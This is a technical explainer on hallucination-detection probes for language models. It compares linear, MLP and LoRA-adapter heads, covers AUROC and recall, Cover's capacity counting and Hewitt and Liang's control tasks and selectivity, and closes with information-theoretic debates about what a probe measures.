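# Linear, nonlinear and fine-tuned probes for detecting hallucinations in language models

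## What a hallucination probe is, and the three kinds of head

A hallucination probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts whether the text is false. A hallucination is output that sounds plausible but is wrong, such as a misdated treaty, a citation to an article nobody wrote, or a court case that never took place. Looking up every claim can catch such errors, but this is slow and expensive. Another method is to have the model answer the same question ten times and measure how much the answers disagree, which multiplies the computation needed. A probe takes much less work than either method because it uses activations the model already computes to generate text.

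The smallest probes compute a single weighted sum of the language model's activations. Others are small neural networks, and the largest retrain part of the language model along with the classifier. The larger probes often score higher, but the improvement is harder to interpret than it looks.

### Hidden states and labels

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector in two steps. An attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step transforms each vector on its own. The vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is called its hidden state, $h_i^{(\ell)}$. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's openly downloadable model, has 32 layers, and each hidden state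 has 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A 500-token answer therefore produces 16,000 hidden states.

Nobody designed any of those 4,096 numbers to stand for truth, but *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives a reason to look for it there, based on next-word prediction. The sentence "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that people used to believe this, while the true version is more likely to be followed by text about the other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well has to process the two sentences differently. This doesn't prove that the model tracks truth, because it may treat a famous misconception differently only because it is famous, and may not treat an obscure wrong date differently at all.

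Training a probe requires labeled hidden states. The coarsest scheme gives one label to a whole answer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses this scheme. Given a question and the model's answer, the task is to predict $y$, which is 1 if the answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. One hidden state then has to represent the entire answer, and its position matters. A probe can read the state just before the answer begins, to predict an error in advance, or the state at the second-last token, which comes after nearly all of the answer.

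A long answer is rarely all right or all wrong, so its parts need separate labels. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had language models write long factual answers, then had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, check them using web search. Claude picked out the entities (names, dates, places, citations) and marked each as supported, not supported, or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted both of the last two as hallucinated, so the label covers any entity the checker could not confirm, a slightly broader category than false entities.

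The labels are decent but noisy. A human annotator who independently checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a separate test, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The pipeline caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. A probe trained on such labels learns some of their mistakes, and because the test data are labeled the same way, even a perfect detector of falsehood would score below 1.

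Each token takes the label of the entity it belongs to, and tokens outside any entity get 0. Detection is then a binary classification problem, in which the probe takes a vector and outputs the probability $p_i$ that token $i$ is part of a hallucination.

There remains the matter of getting from tokens back to entities. Obeso and colleagues score a span of tokens by its highest-scoring token:

$$\text{score}(s) = \max_{i \in s} p_i$$

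In the paper's example, the phrase "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong. Suppose the four tokens score 0.05, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.85. The span takes the highest score, 0.85, whereas an average of 0.31 would have hidden the error. However, under this rule a longer span is more likely to get a high score by chance. The effect is probably modest, because most spans in the paper's data are short (the median is 5 tokens, and nine in ten have 13 or fewer), but it could improve a probe's results even if the probe detects nothing about truth.

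The same maximum also enters the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty of $-\log p$ when the label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is 0, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because background tokens would otherwise dominate the loss. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1. Early on, the loss pushes the probe to give every token in a hallucinated span a high score; later, one high-scoring token in the span is enough.

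### AUROC and recall

The two main metrics for comparing probes are AUROC and recall at 10% false positives. AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated item scores above a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Recall at 10% false positives is the share of hallucinations a probe catches when it wrongly flags 10% of correct items.

For example, a probe might give ten correct items scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80, and four hallucinated items scores of 0.33, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. The hallucinated item at 0.90 scores higher than all ten correct items, those at 0.70 and 0.60 score higher than nine each, and the one at 0.33 scores higher than six. The hallucinated item therefore scores higher in 34 of the 40 possible pairs of a hallucinated and a correct item, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. A threshold just above 0.55 flags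 one correct item (the 0.80) and three of the four hallucinated items, so recall at that threshold is 75%.

Another probe might give the same scores to the correct items but score the hallucinations 0.37, 0.38, 0.85 and 0.90. The wins are 7, 7, 10 and 10, which is 34 again, so AUROC is still 0.85. But only two hallucinations clear the threshold, and recall drops to 50%. AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones that no one would use in practice, so recall is worth checking as well.

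On real data, a probe with a respectable AUROC can still be far from useful as a detector. The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.85 on long answers and a recall of 59% at a 10% false positive rate. If one entity in ten were hallucinated, a thousand entities would yield about 59 true alarms and 90 false ones. AUROC and recall don't reflect the share of alarms that are false, because they don't depend on how common hallucinations are.

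### Three heads

The probe head is the part that turns a hidden state into a score. The simplest is the linear probe:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Trained with binary cross-entropy loss, it is ordinary logistic regression. The weights form a vector $w$, which is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe's output depends only on how far along that direction a state lies. Training changes only $w$ and $b$, so the language model stays frozen.

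An MLP probe (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron, an old name for a simple neural network) puts hidden layers between the state and the score:

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \quad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 a_1 + b_2), \quad a_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_3 a_2 + b_3), \quad p = \sigma(w \cdot a_3 + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the extra layers would add nothing. With it, the head can respond to combinations of features. Suppose a hidden state records only two things: whether a sentence matches a known fact when any "not" is ignored, and whether the sentence contains a "not". "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, while "Paris is in Spain" is false and "Paris is not in Spain" is true. No weighted sum of the two features classifies all four sentences correctly, but a small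 network does so easily. The example illustrates the difficulty of deciding whether a network has read the truth of a sentence from the hidden state or computed it.

The adapter probe keeps the linear head and changes the hidden state beneath it. It uses a technique called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed as a cheap way to fine-tune large models. Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices. Each such matrix $W$ takes a vector $x$ and returns $Wx$, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ frozen and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

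$$Wx \;\rightarrow\; Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns. The rank $r$ is small. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ maps those numbers to an output of length $d$, so the correction can depend on only $r$ features of the input and can change the output in only $r$ directions. In practice, $BA$ is also multiplied by a constant, $\alpha/r$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning would adjust 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 16 have 131,072 in total. Hu and colleagues found that ranks as low as one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, whose vectors are 12,288 numbers long.

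In an adapter probe these corrections go into all the layers below the head, and the score is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{h} + b)$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the hidden state that the model produces with $W + BA$ in place of $W$. The training signal runs from the hallucination labels through the head and down into the adapters, so all of them learn together. Hu and colleagues start $B$ at zero. With that choice $BA$ is zero too, and an adapter probe begins its training as exactly a linear head on an unaltered model. Whatever it gains afterwards over a fully trained linear probe has to come from changing the states.

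An MLP probe can only transform the single hidden state it receives. Adapters also work inside the attention step, where they can change what a token collects from earlier tokens, so the head can receive information that was not in the original hidden state. They can also change the text the model goes on to write, which no probe on a frozen model does.

### Counting parameters

Obeso and colleagues place the head 95% of the way up the model's layers, rounding down, which is layer 30 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The linear head there has 4,096 weights and one constant, for a total of 4,097 parameters.

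An MLP probe with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units has 1,090,049 parameters, nearly all of them in the first layer. That layer has $4{,}096 \times 256$ weights and 256 constants, or 1,048,832 parameters. The next two layers have 32,896 and 8,256 parameters, and the output layer has 65.

The adapter parameter count assumes rank 16 on every weight matrix in the 30 layers up to the head. A Llama layer has seven of these matrices, four in attention and three in the feed-forward step. The adapter on each matrix adds parameters equal to the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. The key and value matrices are narrower than the other attention matrices because Llama 3 shares keys and values among groups of attention heads.

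| Matrices in one layer | Dimensions | Adapter parameters at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Query, output | 4,096 and 4,096 | 131,072 each |
| Key, value | 4,096 and 1,024 | 81,920 each |
| Gate, up, down | 4,096 and 14,336 | 294,912 each |
| All seven | | 1,310,720 |

Thirty layers have a total of 39.3 million parameters, which is half a percent of the language model's size and some 9,600 times the linear head's. Rank 16 is only an example. The count is proportional to the rank, so rank 8 would give about 20 million parameters and rank 1 would give 2.5 million, still more than twice as many as the MLP probe has.

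Parameter counts are a rough guide to a head's capacity, meaning how many different labellings of the training data it can fit. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 4,097 points into two groups in any way, provided the points are not specially aligned. Even a linear probe can therefore, in principle, fit random labels on a few thousand training examples, though a head with ten thousand times as many parameters has more capacity to memorise.

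### From SAPLMA to linear heads

The network with 256, 128 and 64 units is SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. They built a dataset of 6,084 short statements on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements. For five of the topics, they wrote true statements from a table of facts and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. For example, a true statement gives hydrogen's atomic number as 1, and a false one gives it as 34. They fed each statement to a language model, recorded the hidden states, and trained the network on five topics for five epochs (passes through the data) before testing it on the sixth. They held out a topic so that the probe could not pass the test by memorising facts about the training topics.

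Averaged over the topics, accuracy was 71% with Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2-7b, where guessing gives 50%. Both figures come from the best of the five layers tried, so they slightly overstate the method's accuracy. An identical network using sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached 54%. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it directly also gave 54%.

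All of this was in the paired-example setting, where a dataset supplies ready-made true and false statements. Azaria and Mitchell also tried a small free-form setting, with 245 statements that OPT had generated. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 64%, depending on the layer. Tuning the decision threshold on some of the same statements raised the best accuracy to 71% and changed which layer was best.

SAPLMA was not compared with a linear head, so the paper doesn't show whether its hidden layers helped. Several groups soon suggested that a linear direction separates true statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, later tested both kinds of head on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Both reached an AUROC of at least 0.96, so the nonlinear head's extra million parameters could add very little, at least on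 sentences this simple. Prompting the newer model with six examples also reached that score, so the task had become easy. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, used RAGTruth, a harder dataset of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. They found that much of the success of state-of-the-art detectors came from a spurious correlation in the data. When they controlled for it, the detectors did no better than supervised linear probes.

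Linear heads became the usual starting point, but researchers kept using larger ones. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) brought back the MLP head to score individual tokens, again at 95% of the model's depth. Obeso and colleagues added adapters, which raised AUROC on long answers from 0.85 to 0.89 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

A gain like that is useful to anyone who just wants to catch more false statements, but it doesn't by itself show whether the information was already in the hidden state or the larger head learned to judge truth from the labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes a property that a hidden state encodes from one that a complex probe computes from it, as the small network did with Paris and the word "not". The distinction also matters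 in practice, because a head that has learned its own way of judging truth from 25,000 labelled answers may go wrong on answers unlike those.

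## Control tasks: testing how much a probe learns by itself

How much a probe can learn from its labels alone depends on its capacity, which is the number of different labellings of the training data it can fit. A hundred statements can be labelled true or false in $2^{100}$ ways. A probe that can fit all of these labellings will fit the correct one too, so its success on the training data is no evidence about the hidden states.

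### Noise, memorised names and shortcuts

Spare capacity can cause several problems in a probe, and each needs its own test. One is fitting noise, which happens when the probe learns the labels of individual training examples, including the wrong ones. If the automatic checker wrongly marks a correct date as hallucinated, a large enough head can learn that hidden state as an exception. An ordinary held-out test detects this, because the probe does well on the training examples but badly on new ones.

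It is harder to notice when a probe has memorised words and names. Suppose an invented court case appears forty times in the training answers, always labelled "hallucinated". A probe can learn to recognise the case's name and then classify new test answers containing that name correctly. This raises the held-out score even though the probe has only memorised a list of invented names.

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to truth. If the fake citations in a dataset have longer titles than the real ones, a probe can do well by measuring length, even on names that weren't in its training data. Test data from the same source contain the same pattern, so detecting a shortcut requires data from another source or a baseline computed from the text alone. Dubanowska and colleagues found a spurious correlation of this kind in RAGTruth.

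Control tasks measure how easily a probe can memorise words. They don't show whether a probe relies on a shortcut, because random labels remove any shortcut present in the original labels.

### How much a linear probe can fit

A linear probe can memorise a great deal in a space with thousands of dimensions, although researchers often choose one because a single weighted sum looks too simple to memorise much. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) calculated how many random labels a linear classifier can memorise. He used a counting theorem that is usually named after him, although several mathematicians had proved it earlier.

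Take $p$ points in $N$ dimensions, and let $C(p, N)$ be the number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can produce, out of $2^p$ in all. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the number by adding one point at a time. Any boundary that produces a labelling of the first $p$ points also puts the new point on one side or the other, so each labelling extends to at least one labelling of $p+1$ points. It extends to two if some boundary that produces it can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a particular point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(p, N-1)$ labellings that extend to two. Therefore

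$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1)$$

and, since a single point has two labellings,

$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

A probe with a bias (the constant $b$) can place its boundary away from the origin. The bias works like appending a 1 to every hidden state, so it adds one dimension to the count. With two features and a bias, $N$ is 3, and four points have $2 \times (1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no line can produce are the true-false pattern of the four Paris sentences from the previous section and its reverse.

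For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, $N$ is 4,097. With 4,097 points or fewer, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^p$, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of them. With 8,194 points, the sum includes half of the coefficients, and the probe can fit half of all labellings. The fraction falls steeply around that number. By the normal approximation to the binomial, a linear probe can fit about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 points but only about 1% of the labellings of 8,400. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per weight.

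A linear probe on hidden states of 4,096 numbers could in principle fit almost any assignment of true and false to Azaria and Mitchell's 6,084 statements, including one made by tossing a coin.

A perfect fit of this sort has little predictive value. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two boundaries can both fit all the training labels but classify that point differently. Among separable labellings, the share that leaves a new point ambiguous is $C(p, N-1)/C(p, N)$, which is still about 98% at 8,194 training points. Cover's calculation leaves out two things that help in practice: real examples of the same category tend to lie close together, and training tends to put the boundary in the middle of the gap between categories.

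The count also assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Real data can badly violate this condition. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extend the theory to data that occupy only a small part of the space, and find that capacity then depends on the number of dimensions the data span. If a set of hidden states lay in a 500-dimensional subspace, a linear probe's capacity would be about 1,000 points, however many components the vectors had.

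In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) measured how many directions account for most of the variation among a language model's hidden states. One or two were enough in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed hundreds at every depth. Variance is only a rough guide to a probe's capacity, because a probe can still use directions with very little variance if its weights can grow large enough.

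The amount of training data matters as much as the dimension. A linear probe trained on one hidden state per answer, with a few thousand answers, can fit any set of labels. If it trains on every token of 25,000 long answers, it has far more labels than it could fit if they were random. A probe's being linear therefore doesn't guarantee that it hasn't memorised its data, so it makes sense to measure how much a given probe can memorise from a given set of hidden states.

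### Random labels that stay fixed

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to test how much a probe learns by itself. At the time, researchers were using probes to study what language models had learned about grammar. A typical probe read the hidden state of a word and predicted its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Accuracies were high, but it was unclear whether the hidden states already encoded the grammar or the probe had learned it during its own training.

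A control task keeps the hidden states and the set of possible labels but replaces the real labels with random ones. Each word type (a distinct word in the vocabulary) gets one random label, and every occurrence of the word keeps that label in both the training and the test sentences. If "walk" gets the label "adverb", it counts as an adverb whatever its role in the sentence.

The language model could not have learned these labels, so to succeed on new sentences, a probe has to identify each word from its hidden state and apply the label it learned for that word in training. Its highest expected score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus whatever it gets right by chance on the others.

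Hewitt and Liang contrast this with earlier experiments that tested whether a network could fit pure noise. Those experiments gave every training example its own random label, so two occurrences of "walk" could have different labels. A probe that fits such labels still does no better than chance on new examples, because the labels follow no rule. In a control task, the labels follow a rule that also applies to new examples, so the task can detect memorisation that raises accuracy on a held-out test.

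Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks as standard practice, but they define one as assigning random labels to inputs and don't mention that every occurrence of a word must get the same label. Someone who followed that definition literally could shuffle labels across examples, which is a different check whose results mean something different.

The measure that comes out of a control task is selectivity:

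$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The control accuracy comes from a second probe of the same design, trained from scratch on the random labels.

A small example shows how two equally accurate probes can differ. The test set has 20 words, each a noun or a verb, and the training data contain the same words in the same proportions.

| Word | Occurrences as noun | Occurrences as verb | Control label |
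|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 0 | noun |
| tree | 4 | 0 | verb |
| eat | 0 | 4 | verb |
| sing | 0 | 4 | noun |
| walk | 1 | 3 | noun |

One probe works as a lookup table. It identifies the word and gives the tag that the word had most often in training. It mislabels only the one "walk" that is a noun, so its accuracy is 19 out of 20, or 95%. The other probe has access to only one feature of the hidden state, which records whether the word is a noun or a verb in its sentence. If that feature is wrong for one of the 20 words, this probe also scores 95%.

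Both probes then train again on the control labels. The lookup table stores the new labels and gets all 20 right, for a selectivity of 95 − 100 = −5 points. The other probe can't distinguish "dog" from "tree" because it detects only that both are nouns. It scores best by answering "noun" every time, which is right for "dog", "sing" and "walk", or 12 words out of 20. Its selectivity is 95 − 60 = 35 points.

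The lookup table's score is negative because the control task can be easier than the real one for a probe that is good at memorising. A control label depends only on the word, while a real tag also depends on the sentence.

### Linear probes and small networks on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates the wide use of transformers. It has two layers that take context into account, and most of the experiments used the first. The text came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences annotated for grammar, and the training set contained 39,832 sentences.

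One task was part-of-speech tagging with 45 possible tags. Its control task gave each word a random tag, with common tags more likely than rare ones, as in the real data. The other task was dependency edge prediction, in which the probe has to find each word's grammatical parent. In "The dog chased the cat", the parent of "dog" is "chased". The control task for dependency edges randomly assigned each word one of three rules: its parent is always the word itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last.

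Tagging used a linear probe and MLP probes with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, a bilinear probe replaced the linear one because finding a word's parent requires comparing two words. It scores a candidate parent $j$ for word $i$ as $h_j^\top A h_i$, where $A$ is a learned matrix. The score is a weighted sum of the products of each number in one hidden state with each number in the other.

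The table gives accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity in percentage points. Hewitt and Liang did not restrict the capacity of the default probes, and they picked the tuned probes' settings by hand for high selectivity. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Task and probe | Default: real | Control | Selectivity | Tuned: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
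| Tagging, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tagging, MLP, 1 layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Tagging, MLP, 2 layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Edges, MLP, 1 layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Edges, MLP, 2 layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The default linear and MLP probes scored within 0.1 points of each other on tagging, but the MLP probes were far better at learning random tags, so the extra 0.1 points could easily come from extra memorisation. The linear probe also memorises a good deal, since its 71.2% on the control task is far above chance with 45 tags to choose from. The score is partly this high because it counts every occurrence of a word. The hundred or so most frequent words make up about half of ordinary English text, so a probe that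 learned only those words would already tag about half the text correctly.

Hewitt and Liang also trained ten probes of each kind and found that the two kinds made different errors. The MLP probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often mistook a singular name ending in "s", such as the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for a plural proper noun. The linear probes made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang guess that the MLP probes themselves combined a sign of plurality with a sign of being a name. If they are right, this is the same kind of computation that the small network performed on the Paris sentences, and here it made the probes worse.

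Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The default linear probe tagged words with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which is closer to the input, so some of that layer's advantage in accuracy may come from the probe memorising words. Hewitt and Liang also passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network with random weights. A linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy on its output, with a selectivity of 20.6. The accuracies alone might therefore suggest that training had added almost no grammatical information to the second layer.

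### Limiting what a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting how much a probe can learn. Narrowing the probe worked best for tagging. They limited the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, so that its output could depend on only ten directions in the hidden state, and cut the MLP probes' hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10. The one-layer MLP's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6% on the control task but by only 0.1 points on the real task, so nearly all of the hidden layer had been unnecessary for the real task.

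Probes with hidden layers of hundreds of units remain common. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), for example, uses one layer of 256 units on hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Cutting that layer to 10 units would leave the probe with 40,981 parameters, ten times as many as a linear probe.

Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, randomly sets some of the inputs and hidden units to zero during training. It did little for the MLP probes. At a rate of 0.4, the selectivity of the two-layer MLP on tagging went down from 4.2 to 3.4, and the one-layer MLP's fell slightly too. The bilinear probe, in contrast, improved a lot. Its selectivity on dependency edges rose from 6.6 to 16.7, and its accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.4%. (The text of the paper quotes 16.7 as the default figure, but its table of results lists it under dropout.)

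Weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked well for dependency edges at the right strength. It raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Training on fewer sentences helped with tagging, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of separate word labels, but it lowered accuracy on dependency edges too much to be useful. Stopping training early barely affected tagging, though it made the MLP probes somewhat more selective on dependency edges. None of these methods worked across a broad range of settings, so finding a selective MLP probe required searching over settings. Linear and bilinear probes were fairly selective without these methods.

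Even after this tuning, the linear and bilinear probes were the most selective on their tasks, but an MLP was the most accurate probe on dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, and that an MLP can be the right choice if its designer also tunes it for selectivity.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. Before tuning, both MLP probes beat the bilinear probe, by 3.3 and 4.9 points. After tuning, the one-layer MLP was half a point behind the bilinear probe, with similar selectivity, so its earlier lead depended on capacity that it could also use to memorise. Only the two-layer MLP stayed ahead, with 92.8% against the bilinear probe's 91.0%, but its selectivity was lower, at 3.0 against 7.9. Its lead may come from structure that only a nonlinear probe can read, or from memorised words.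 Hewitt and Liang also chose the settings on the same sentences they used to report the results, so the 1.8-point gap is a little less reliable.

Earlier researchers had likened probes to thermometers, which only register what is there. Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

### Larger models and other kinds of control

Linear probes have kept their advantage on models newer and larger than ELMo. Li and Subramani ran the same kind of control task on 25 models, up to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their probes predicted a word's inflection (plural or past tense, for example) and its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. The MLP probes had a single hidden layer of 64 units. The results below are for English text, halfway through the layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

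| Task | Linear: accuracy | Selectivity | MLP: accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 97.4 | 48.2 | 97.7 | 41.4 |
| Lexeme | 79.6 | 14.6 | 85.7 | 7.9 |

On lexemes, the MLP was 6 points more accurate than the linear probe but half as selective. On the random labels, it was almost 13 points more accurate, so Li and Subramani attribute some of its advantage to memorisation. Judged by accuracy on lexemes alone, the MLP would appear to have found information that the linear probe missed.

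One exception was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, where the MLP was more selective than the linear probe on inflection, with 64.7 against 58.9 halfway up the model. This may be because the MLP trained poorly. Some activations in that model have values of around 8,000, which may make MLP probes hard to train. At the lowest layer, the MLP's accuracy on inflection was only 66.6%, against 91.3% for the linear probe. A probe that trains badly will also be bad at memorising, and that alone can raise its selectivity.

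Selectivity can also be low for reasons that have little to do with the probe. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used it with linear probes to track what two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, learned during training. Selectivity stayed negative for two of the twelve properties they studied: the distance between a word and its grammatical parent, and the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both depend heavily on the rest of the sentence, so the control task's labels, which depend only on the word, are probably easier to learn. A negative score therefore doesn't show that the hidden states lack the information. Comparing two probes on the same task and the same hidden states is safer than comparing selectivity across tasks, though the same-task comparison also has critics.

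A control task based on words also stops being informative if the training and test sets share no words. A probe can't look up a test word it never saw in training, so it would score no better than chance on the random labels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, leaves out control tasks for this reason. Azaria and Mitchell's test on a held-out topic gives some of the same protection against memorization.

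Control tasks can assign random labels to units other than words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes read hidden states from different points in a model's written reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was. The researchers therefore gave each position a fixed random label and subtracted the control task's AUROC from the real task's, instead of subtracting accuracies. For a hallucination probe, the natural unit would be the entity, since a probe trained on thousands of names, dates and citations could learn which ones tend to be wrong.

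## Objections to selectivity, and other ways to measure what a probe adds

Selectivity assumes a difference between reading a property from a hidden state and learning to predict it from labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) deny that this difference exists and argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however large. If they are right, an MLP probe that beats a linear one gives a better estimate of what the hidden states contain, and its capacity to memorise doesn't matter.

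### The data-processing argument

The argument starts from a premise about what probes are for. Pimentel and colleagues hold that a probe should estimate the mutual information between a hidden state $h$ and a label $y$:

$$I(y;h) = H(y) - H(y \mid h)$$

The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label without the hidden state. It is 1 bit if true and false statements are equally common. $H(y \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor with access to the hidden state.

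A real probe's expected cross-entropy loss equals $H(y \mid h)$ plus a nonnegative penalty for the gap between its probabilities and the correct ones. Subtracting the loss from $H(y)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. If $H(y)$ is 1 bit, a linear probe with a loss of 0.6 bits shows that the hidden states contain at least 0.4 bits of information about truth, and an MLP probe with a loss of 0.5 bits raises that bound to 0.5 bits. Narrowing the MLP to make it more selective would loosen the bound if doing so raised the loss.

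The final premise is the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can never add information about anything else. A language model computes its hidden states from the text by a fixed procedure, so they can't hold more information about a label than the text does. They don't hold less either, provided that no two texts produce the same hidden states, because the text is then recoverable in principle. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since an exact coincidence between two vectors of real numbers is vanishingly unlikely. Together the two directions give

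$$I(y;\text{text}) \ge I(y;h) \ge I(y;\text{text})$$

so the two quantities are equal.

The result is even stranger for hallucinations than for grammar. Whether a clear factual statement is true depends only on the statement and the world, so an ideal predictor could label it correctly from the text alone. By this measure, every layer of every language model, even one with random weights, has full information about truth. Anything a model has learned about history is stored in its weights, which are part of the processing, and mutual information doesn't measure what the processing contributes.

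Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would provide insights about language and none about the hidden states. They also object to control tasks because the best solution to one is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. This objection is weaker for hallucination detection, because a probe that has memorised a list of invented court cases has learned mostly about its training data.

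Their experiments compared BERT, whose states reflect context, with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore it. On part-of-speech tagging, probes did worse with BERT in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. By the inequality, a perfect probe could not do worse with BERT, because the word itself is recoverable from BERT's state, but the trained probes had too little data to recover it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

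### Usable information

In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defended the original distinction by rearranging the same equation. A probe's loss is $H(y) - I(y;h)$ plus the penalty, so a low loss can come from an informative hidden state or from a probe that fits the task well. That is true, but the penalty is also small when a linear probe reads a clearly encoded feature, so a small penalty doesn't show that the probe learned the task itself. Zhu and Rudzicz also report that selectivity and the criterion of Pimentel and colleagues, which compares hidden states with a control representation, lead to similar choices of probe. But the rank correlation between the two was only 0.09 to 0.16 over more than 10,000 settings.

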